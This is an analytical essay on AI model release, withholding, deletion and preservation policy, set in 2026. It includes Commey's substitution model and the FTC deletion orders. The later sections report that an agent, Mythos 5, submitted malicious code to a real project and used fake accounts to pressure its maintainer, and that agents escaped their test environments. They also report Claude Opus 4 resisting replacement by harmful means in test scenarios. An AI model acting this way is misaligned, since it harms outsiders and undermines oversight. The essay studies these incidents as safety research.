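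But these firms maintain the software that everyone else uses. A hospital outside Glasswing was also safer once its browser and operating system had been repaired. Each additional participant was another possible route for misuse, as the contractor incident had shown on the first day. Starting with the makers of the most widely used software was sensible for a first step of a few weeks.

It worked less well for organizations with their own specialized systems. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Many were in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors it admitted were poorly represented in the first group. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Fable 5 came out seven days later, so a water company in the second group had at most a week's head start, compared with two months for Microsoft. Since a successful attack on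 a water system could endanger lives, that order of priority is hard to justify on safety grounds alone.

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had invited about 200 by the general release. In October it replaced the hand-picked list with an application process for security professionals. The new process has three levels of access, and Anthropic said Glasswing members would move to the one called Specialized Access. An open process is fairer to capable defenders whom nobody at Anthropic knows. But Anthropic still judges the applications, and it has a commercial interest in the customers it approves.

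### The November pause

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced). Its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

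On the same day that the release pause was announced, Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. News reports tended to conflate the two, but they address different dangers. The release pause keeps finished models from people who might misuse them. The training delay gives Anthropic time to make the next model's weights harder to steal and its behavior safer, and Amodei said it could last beyond January. Keeping a model inside the company is not enough if the model itself misbehaves. According to CyberScoop, models from several developers had escaped their test environments over the summer and in some cases broken into real systems.

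The publicity charge came up again because Anthropic had gone public that month and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A rise in the share price doesn't show why a company paused, and delaying product launches costs money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and hopes its example will push competitors to adopt similar practices.

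Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. A release pause at one company does not slow development elsewhere, or even inside that company.

The pause ends when the classifiers improve, which is a better condition than a date alone, but Anthropic decides whether they have improved enough. Anthropic also judged its own safeguards in June, when it released Fable 5 a week after saying that adequate ones did not yet exist. The condition would be more convincing if an outside tester had the power to extend the pause. Anthropic said in October that approved security professionals would get its new models as they arrived. If it does this during the pause, defenders will again have them before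 the general public, this time with no set date for wider release.

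## Whom does withholding an AI model delay?

A developer that holds back an AI model hopes to slow down people who would misuse it. Some of them may get a similar model anyway, while people who wanted the model for defense go without. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written after the dispute over GPT-2, sets out how to compare these effects.

They ask whether each group would get the knowledge without publication, and whether it could use it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

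| Attacker | Could use the research | Would have it anyway | Enabled by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | 95% | 90% | About 10% |
| Criminal group | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Lone novice | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Shevlane and Dafoe warn developers against considering only the state agency when they judge the harm of publishing. The most capable attackers are the hardest to affect, so a developer that considers only them will conclude that publishing does little harm. The harm also depends on what the developer publishes. Model weights take less skill to use than a paper, so they might enable 40 percent of novices instead of 5 percent.

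For defenders, it also matters whether a fix exists and how hard it is to spread. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. But a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Many misuses of AI are also hard to patch. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, for example, exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication helps security less in AI than in computer security. An AI model that finds software flaws should be one of the better cases for defenders, but the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws suggests that even software fixes spread more slowly than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed.

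They also say researchers shouldn't publish something just because another group soon will, and should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is sensible among developers who might agree on a rule, since otherwise each can use the others as an excuse to publish. The advice is harder to follow for a developer that has no influence over a foreign rival and still has to plan for that rival's release.

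### How fast each group finds a substitute

Commey turned these questions into a mathematical model in July 2026 and has since revised it. It has three main groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal weights, buy access through a middleman, build their own AI model or use a foreign one.
- Distributed defenders, such as small utilities and open-source maintainers, have fewer ways to get a substitute.
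- Opportunistic adversaries will misuse a tool that is easy to get but won't go to much trouble to find one.

The developer can offer controlled access through its own service, give defenders a period of early access, or publish the weights immediately. It can publish them with minimal restrictions or with safeguards, though skilled users can remove the safeguards.

If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year, the share of the group that has one after $t$ years is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for distributed defenders. After one year of withholding, about 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders have a substitute. The gap is widest after about 15 months and then shrinks as the defenders catch up.

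Withholding therefore gives these adversaries an advantage over defenders, which Commey calls access inversion. Immediate release would remove this advantage. A year later, 50 percent of defenders would have the capability only because of the release, compared with 39 percent of the adversaries.

Even if withholding an AI model delays more defenders than adversaries, releasing it can help adversaries more, because the model may be more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, only 14 percent of adversaries still lack a substitute after a year, compared with 61 percent of defenders. But the model is five times as useful to adversaries, so release adds slightly more to their total capability than to the defenders' (0.68 units against 0.61).

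A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how restrictions can slow defenders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and got into the company's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but safeguards meant for attackers caused the models to refuse because the records contained real attack material. The staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody has published how often such refusals happen or how much the open-weight model sped up the response.

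### How opportunistic attackers reverse the conclusion

The comparison so far has left out the opportunists. Commey models their misuse as a yearly cost and doesn't give a rate at which they find substitutes, but that rate is in effect close to zero. At 0.05 a year, for example, only about 5 percent would have a substitute after a year. Withholding stops nearly all of them, even if it barely slows a state agency.

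In a simplified version of the model, Commey proves that there can be a tipping point. Let $A$ be the advantage of controlled access over broad release if sophisticated adversaries never found a substitute. Let $M$ be the most that their finding substitutes could subtract from that advantage, and let $\theta=A/M$. Broad release becomes better once the sophisticated adversaries' rate exceeds

$$\lambda^*=\rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta},$$

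where $\rho$ is the discount rate, which makes later harms and benefits count for less. Commey sets it at 0.35 a year.

If $\theta$ is 0.6, the tipping point is 0.525. The sophisticated adversaries' rate of 0.95 is higher, so release is better. If more opportunistic misuse raises $\theta$ to 0.8, the tipping point rises to 1.4 and controlled access is better, although the sophisticated adversaries' rate has not changed. If $\theta$ reaches 1, controlled access is better however fast they are.

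Deterring opportunists is also the reason to include safeguards that experts can remove. Commey assumes these safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work 13 percent less effective. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends on how much harm opportunists would do, which people still dispute.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open AI models, argued in autumn 2026 that releasing the weights of Claude Mythos Preview would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Lambert's evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of a comparable model, GLM-5.3. A surge of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to this view but was nervous about it. The surge is hard to interpret, because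 defenders looking for flaws also increase the number that become public. A month without disaster is also weak evidence about the risk of releasing weights that will remain available for years.

### Will defenders finish in time?

A defender-first window works only if defenders put protection in place before the window closes and before adversaries find a substitute. Suppose that a selected defender finishes at a rate of $\mu$ a year and an adversary finds a substitute at a rate of $\lambda$. The chance that the defender finishes in a short interval $dt$ around time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}\,dt$. The chance that the adversary has no substitute by then is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the two are independent, we can multiply them and add up the results over a window of length $\tau$:

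$$\int_0^{\tau}\mu e^{-\mu t}e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

This matches Commey's Proposition 5. If defenders take six months on average ($\mu=2$), $\lambda=0.95$ and the window is half a year, the chance is about 52 percent. Commey's baseline uses a higher deployment rate, $\mu=2.5$, which gives 60 percent.

| Defenders' rate | Adversaries' rate | Window | Defender first | Adversary first | Neither in time |
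|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 63 days | 27% | 13% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.95 | Half a year | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.95 | One year | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.95 | Half a year | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 4 | One year | 11% | 88% | 1% |

The first row uses the length of Claude Mythos Preview's window. With a half-year window, doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling the window's length. At the slower speed, defenders would succeed only 68 percent of the time even with an endless window, because adversaries would often be faster. The last row is one of Commey's examples of a window that seems long but is nearly useless.

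Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a more favorable conclusion about such windows of early access for defenders. In their simulations, a defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it, while an attacker has fewer steps. If both sides get each new AI model at the same time, attacks become about a quarter more frequent between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, and defenders end up only slightly better off. Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the simulated cases. For Mythos Preview, the best window was about 168 days.

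That number is less reliable than it looks, mainly because Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer releases the new model. They also had no public data on what delay costs a developer, so they chose a value, and they estimated the AI models' abilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts.

A 168-day window for withholding Mythos Preview, starting on April 7, would have lasted until September 22, and the weights of GLM-5.3 were public by then. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes the two models as similarly strong at building complete attacks without human help. The last part of the window would therefore have protected very little.

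In August, Z.ai itself was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave defenders a kind of head start, which ended permanently when Z.ai later published the weights.

### When each policy does best

Commey's full calculation combines the harm from attacks, the benefits of access and the downside of a release that nobody can undo. The table gives the baseline values in units that have no meaning outside the model. The last column comes from testing 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, spread evenly over ranges Commey chose.

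| Policy | Defenders reached | Yearly cost of opportunistic misuse | Cost of irreversible release | Overall score | Best in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 18% | 0.02 | 0 | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | 48% during the window | 0.02 during the window | 0.38 when it ends | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | 100% | 0.24 | 0.38 | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 100% | 0.62 | 0.52 | −1.96 | 6.8% |

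Each policy is best in some combinations, but the percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access is best in only 7.7 percent of combinations when Commey narrows the ranges, and in 32.3 percent when they are wider. Safeguarded open weights are best more often than any other policy in both tests, though by only about one percentage point in the wider one.

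Controlled access's share of wins varies more with opportunistic misuse than with the speed of adversaries' substitution. It rises from 2.5 to 38.2 percent between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for opportunistic misuse, and falls from 25.3 to 12.9 percent between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for substitution. A developer arguing about release should therefore spend at least as much effort on estimating opportunistic misuse as on guessing what foreign governments already have.

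In Commey's baseline case, the best defender-first window lasts 1.72 years. By then about 80 percent of sophisticated adversaries would have a substitute, leaving little of the head start. The long window does well partly because it postpones opportunistic misuse and the cost of irreversible release. Commey's discount rate reduces a cost of 0.38 to about 0.21 when it is postponed for 1.72 years. People harmed later are still harmed, so discounting is a weak reason to prefer a long window unless defenders use the time. Commey cautions against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year limit.

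The calculation leaves out one advantage of waiting, its option value, because it treats the developer as choosing the length of the window at the start and learning nothing along the way.

### Leaks, partial substitutes and shared shocks

Selected defenders never leak in Commey's model. A simple way to add leaks is to raise the adversaries' rate. If each recipient leaks at a rate of 0.01 a year, 50 recipients add 0.5 to the adversaries' rate and 200 add 2. With defenders finishing at a rate of 2, the chance that a half-year window works falls from 52 percent to 48 percent with 50 recipients, and to 37 percent with 200. More recipients can also protect more systems, so a larger group may still be worthwhile. Hosted access reduces the danger, because a developer can cut off a leaked account.

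The model also doesn't account for substitutes that are good enough for some tasks and not others, as real ones often are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it on short tests of particular hacking skills, but on long simulated attacks it matched one released nearly seven months before. An attacker who needs a model only for short tasks could therefore have a substitute well before an attacker who wants to automate a whole attack.

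Commey also assumes that groups find substitutes independently. But when a rival publishes weights, everyone can download them the same day, including the opportunists whom the first developer was holding back. The rate at which opportunists find substitutes is then no longer near zero, and continued withholding protects much less.

A shared release date also changes the odds that a window works. When $\mu=2$, a five-month window works about 38 percent of the time if adversaries' waits are random and average five months, but 57 percent of the time if they all have to wait exactly five months. The formula can therefore understate the chance that the window works, though the model overstates protection afterward by assuming that control keeps opportunists out.

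### Which inputs could developers measure?

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the easiest input to track. AISI puts it at four to seven months for hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately found a four-month gap for GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer estimate based on GLM-5.3. Commey's baseline implies that a sophisticated adversary waits nearly 13 months on average, which is probably an overestimate for hacking.

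An attacker's wait could still be shorter or longer than the lag. A state might steal weights sooner, while a small group might be unable to run a model it has downloaded. The developer of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. For groups that can run open-weight models, though, cost is becoming less of an obstacle. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with a Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a weaker model from DeepSeek.

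Developers could also measure how long defenders take to go from first access to an installed fix. Landolt and colleagues cite an industry average of about 63 days for software companies to fix known flaws. If deployment takes that long, a half-year window has an 83 percent chance of working under Commey's formula. But the 63 days don't include the time needed to discover the flaw, and volunteers may take much longer than companies. AI companies could track how often their safeguards block legitimate security work, as happened at Hugging Face, and how long it takes to get an exception.

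Harm from opportunists is much harder to measure before release, but developers could at least say which attackers they have in mind. Zhang found that release reviews often leave assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a description, two reviewers can both report a low risk even if one assessed a novice working for a weekend and the other a funded team working for a year.

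Commey recommends tying the length of a defender-first window to tested patches and protected systems. The decision should be reviewed when new foreign weights appear or defenders fail to deploy promised fixes. This is better than choosing a number of days in advance. But waiting for every volunteer to catch up could take years, so the developer should also decide beforehand what share of important systems must be protected before the window ends.

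## Should dangerous or retired AI models be deleted?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model, or retires an old one, still has the weights and could delete them. No leading developer is publicly known to have deleted a model because it was too dangerous to keep. Regulators have ordered companies to delete models for other reasons, and Anthropic has promised to preserve most of its own.

### What a developer would have to delete

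A large AI model leaves behind more than one file, and each leftover is useful to someone who wants the model back.

| What survives | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|
| Final weights on a server or backup | Run the model immediately |
| Checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) | Run a slightly weaker version, or finish the training |
| Compressed or fine-tuned copies | Run a model with most of the same abilities |
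| Other models trained on its outputs | Use some of its abilities |
| Training data and code | Train a similar model, at the full cost of computing |

To delete a model, a developer has to delete its late training checkpoints as well as its final weights, because a checkpoint from the last week of training is nearly the same model. It also has to delete the copies in every data center that ran the model, including those owned by cloud companies.

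Encryption makes deletion easier. If the developer encrypted every stored copy of the model's weights, destroying the key makes them all unreadable, including forgotten backups. The US standards agency NIST recognizes this method, called cryptographic erasure, in its guidance on wiping storage devices. Destroying the key does not affect copies that someone made while the weights were decrypted, and the weights have to be decrypted when the model runs.

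Nobody can prove that no such copy exists. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one does, and that a search would find it 80 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. But if any copy would be somewhere the searchers can't look, such as on a disk in an employee's house, the chance is still 10 percent.

### Withdrawn models and datasets

Once a developer has released an open-weight model, deleting its own copy changes very little. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, but other people already had the weights and uploaded copies to the same site. Withdrawing a model may inconvenience casual users, but anyone determined to misuse it will look for another copy.

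In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, for training face recognition. Microsoft had gathered the photographs from the web without asking the people in them, some of whom were not celebrities in the usual sense. It withdrew the dataset in 2019 after criticism.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or two other collections of pictures of people. They found that researchers were still using MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft withdrew it. Copies remained online, and other researchers had made cleaned or relabeled versions under new names. People had also trained face recognition models on the pictures and shared the models. The withdrawal removed none of these, and someone who downloaded a renamed version might never learn that Microsoft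 had withdrawn the original.

A language model can have descendants in the same way, as LLaMA did when a Stanford team built a chatbot from it. A developer that wants to be able to delete a model later therefore has to control copies from the start and record which models it or its customers built from which.

### Deletion by order of a regulator

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy models built on data they obtained improperly. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making a wrongdoer hand over its profits. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel trace it to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested information about Facebook users.

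The best-documented case is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged in January 2021 that the company had switched on face recognition automatically for most users after saying it would ask first, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commission approved the settlement 4-0.

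The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information, which includes pictures of their faces. For each deletion, the company had to send the commission a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to file a compliance report after a year, which the commission said it would make public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The order lasts 20 years, during which officials can demand records, interview staff who agree, and pose as customers.

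The order does not require an outside expert to watch the deletion or search the company's machines. This weakness is less serious because the order is meant to remove a profit. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, wrote that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms developed with it (Mintz, 2024). A company that hides a copy of its face recognition model can't openly sell it, so the threat of a perjury charge is mostly enough to enforce the order. That threat would be inadequate for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since one hidden copy could do the harm without ever being put on sale.

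Any deletion policy should include an exception like the one in the Everalbum order, which let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in pending litigation. The company had to tell the commission exactly what it was keeping and why, and confirm the deletion within 30 days after the obligation ended. A rule like this would have saved the anthrax cultures that Iowa State University destroyed during the FBI's investigation.

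Later orders followed the same pattern. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes one that required Amazon's camera company, Ring, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, and another against an education technology company. In its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC went further and made the company ask outside firms that had received its customers' images to delete them and anything built from them, though a company can do little more than ask once it has shared the data.

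Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, accepts that deletion can deter wrongdoing but argues that it can be a grossly disproportionate penalty. As worded, the Everalbum order would require a company to destroy a model trained on a billion pictures even if only a hundred of them were tainted. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. His argument is persuasive for large language models, which learn from so much text that the training data for almost every one probably includes something its developer should not have had. It is less persuasive for a small company whose whole product came from its customers' photos.

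### Recent orders and laws

The FTC may now be losing interest in the remedy. Law360 reports that Mark Meador, a commissioner, said in 2026 that no option had been ruled out but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". He spoke on the day the commission announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match that did not require them to delete any data.

Copyright cases have also mostly left the models intact. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, it promised to destroy its pirated book files but not the models it had trained. Courts disagree about whether a model contains the works it learned from. In November 2025, The Decoder reports, a Munich court held that a work memorized in a model's weights counts as a copy, within days of a London ruling that weights contain only learned patterns. If the London ruling is right, the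 weights contain no copy for a court to destroy.

On July 31, 2026, the Munich court went further and ordered the music generator Suno to stop storing six songs in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land. Because these are separate orders, withdrawing the model from Germany might not be enough. Any copy of the weights that Suno kept would still store the songs, and the court also ordered Suno to stop reproducing the songs for training in the United States, so its ruling was not limited to Germany. Suno may therefore have to delete the old weights and train a replacement without the songs.

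Laws about dangerous AI tend not to require deletion. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. All three take the model away from users but let the developer keep it. That seems the right default for a regulator, which can still order deletion later if the developer fails to keep the model safe.

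### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on November 4, promises to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public or uses heavily inside the company. The promise lasts at least as long as Anthropic does. The company gives four reasons to be careful about retiring models:

- Some users prefer an old model even when a newer one is more capable.
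- Researchers still have much to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- In tests, some models behaved harmfully when they faced replacement.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason.

The third reason is based on how Claude Opus 4 behaved in fictional scenarios, where it argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly favored ethical means, but when the scenario left none, it turned to harmful ones. Anthropic hopes that a model will have less reason to act this way if retirement does not mean permanent loss. That might help with future models, if they learn how the company treated earlier ones and believe it. But this is a weak reason to keep any particular model, because weights in storage can't do anything, and a developer should not have to keep a dangerous model because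 it might object.

Research is the strongest reason to keep a model, and storage costs very little. At ordinary cloud prices, storing two terabytes of weights costs a few hundred dollars a year, though guarding them properly costs far more. Keeping models available to users is a separate expense, which Anthropic says rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. That is why it retires them. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers and to developers who ask, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. That model dates from March 2024 and is weak by current standards, so its continued availability doesn't set a precedent for offering a dangerous one.

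The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as going further than anything he had seen from other developers, and asked for more ways to use old models. The promise has two gaps that matter for safety. It does not cover models that Anthropic trained but shelved without much use, and one of those could be the model whose behavior most needed studying. Also, if Anthropic failed, its creditors would own the valuable weights and would not be bound by the promise. Microsoft dealt with a similar problem by endowing the program that guards its withheld protein data and specifying how to replace the guardian.

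### Replaying the July 2026 incident

On July 28, 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking ability and found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organizations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour, according to its *Incident Report*. It had run the test 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took action that nobody had approved. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off.

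In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The records of that run showed that Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, but not whether it would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the model from just before the attack. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing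 reached the internet. The researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every run with all 16. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked anyway in three of 25 runs.

So missing information was not the main cause, and a clearer briefing would not have reliably fixed the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, probably because its training had favored completing tasks. This explanation is a hypothesis, since they did not have details of how Anthropic had trained the model. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model took a settings file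 for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file.

They then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. Each of the other six did so in 8 percent or less, including two that never did. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included a statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

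Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The later models may be safer, or just better at recognizing tests. As researchers build more realistic tests, they could settle this by running the old and new models side by side, but only if someone has kept the old ones.

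If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5 in August, a transcript would have survived, but nobody could have changed one fact in it and rerun the model to see what it did next. Retraining would not have helped much either, because the new model might not have had the same flaw. Still, the replay is better evidence against deleting a model straight after an incident than for keeping it for decades, because Mythos 5 was only a few months old and AISI would have had access to it anyway.

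For the replay, the researchers needed the original transcripts, the method for writing summaries, the model's full written reasoning and a simulator, as well as the weights. If a developer archives only the weights, it may be impossible ten years later to reconstruct the conditions in which the model failed.

### The risk of keeping the weights

Stored weights can be stolen, and the best-protected developers do not claim to be able to stop a determined state. But stolen weights, unlike a stolen virus, usually become less dangerous with time, because other people develop models that are just as good. Suppose that thieves succeed at a rate of $p$ a year, that a theft today would do harm $H$, and that this harm fades at a rate $\lambda$ as substitutes spread. The expected harm from keeping the weights indefinitely is

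$$\int_0^{\infty} p\,e^{-pt}\,H e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{p}{p+\lambda}\,H.$$

If $p$ is 2 percent (an invented figure) and $\lambda$ is 0.95, the rate at which Commey assumes sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the expected harm is about 2 percent of $H$, nearly all of it in the first few years. If substitutes never appeared, the expected harm would reach about 63 percent of $H$ after fifty years.

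Keeping old models is therefore much easier to justify than keeping smallpox, with two exceptions. First, better tools can draw more ability out of an old model than its developer ever saw, so the harm may fade more slowly than the formula assumes. Second, if governments agreed to stop building models above some level of ability, no new substitutes would appear. The stored weights of the last models above the limit would then be rare and dangerous for as long as the agreement lasted, and the case for destroying them would be far stronger.

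For now, a developer that retires a dangerous model can delete most copies and keep one, encrypted and offline. It could split the key among five custodians, some outside the company, so that any three could open the archive. A thief would need three parts of the key, and the custodians could still open the archive if two parts were lost. In the July incident, the danger came from running the model with an internet connection, not from storing it. Researchers who open the archive should therefore have to work without an internet connection, as AISI did in its replay.

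### Removing an ability instead of a model

Developers would face much less pressure to delete a model if they could remove only the dangerous part. The most promising method so far is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, with and without biology text that could help someone do harm. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous topics and performed about as well on everything else.

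The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because their users can retrain them freely.

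Filtering has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a model connected to a search engine may regain some of what the filter took out. Further training on the right data can also weaken the protection. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) found that it partly restored abilities that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 had tried to prevent by leaving certain viruses out of the training data. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general assistant, but hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

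A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after training can't filter the training data without starting again. It can try to erase the knowledge from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning, but this has been unreliable so far. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found that the methods they tested mostly hid information instead of removing it, and other researchers have also often reversed erasures. A model that fails every question about a topic may therefore still contain the information.

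*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its method confines what a model learns from flagged text to a chosen set of weights during training, then sets those weights to zero. This handles unflagged hazardous text better than filtering does, because the model tends to store what it learns from that text in the same weights. In a test that removed biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did after a standard unlearning method. The result may not hold for a model thousands of times larger.

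If it did hold, a developer could keep the full model under guard and give everyone else the version without the dangerous weights. Researchers could still study the full model after an incident. But it would need the same protection as any other dangerous model, so a developer with no use for the hazardous knowledge would do better to filter it out at the start.
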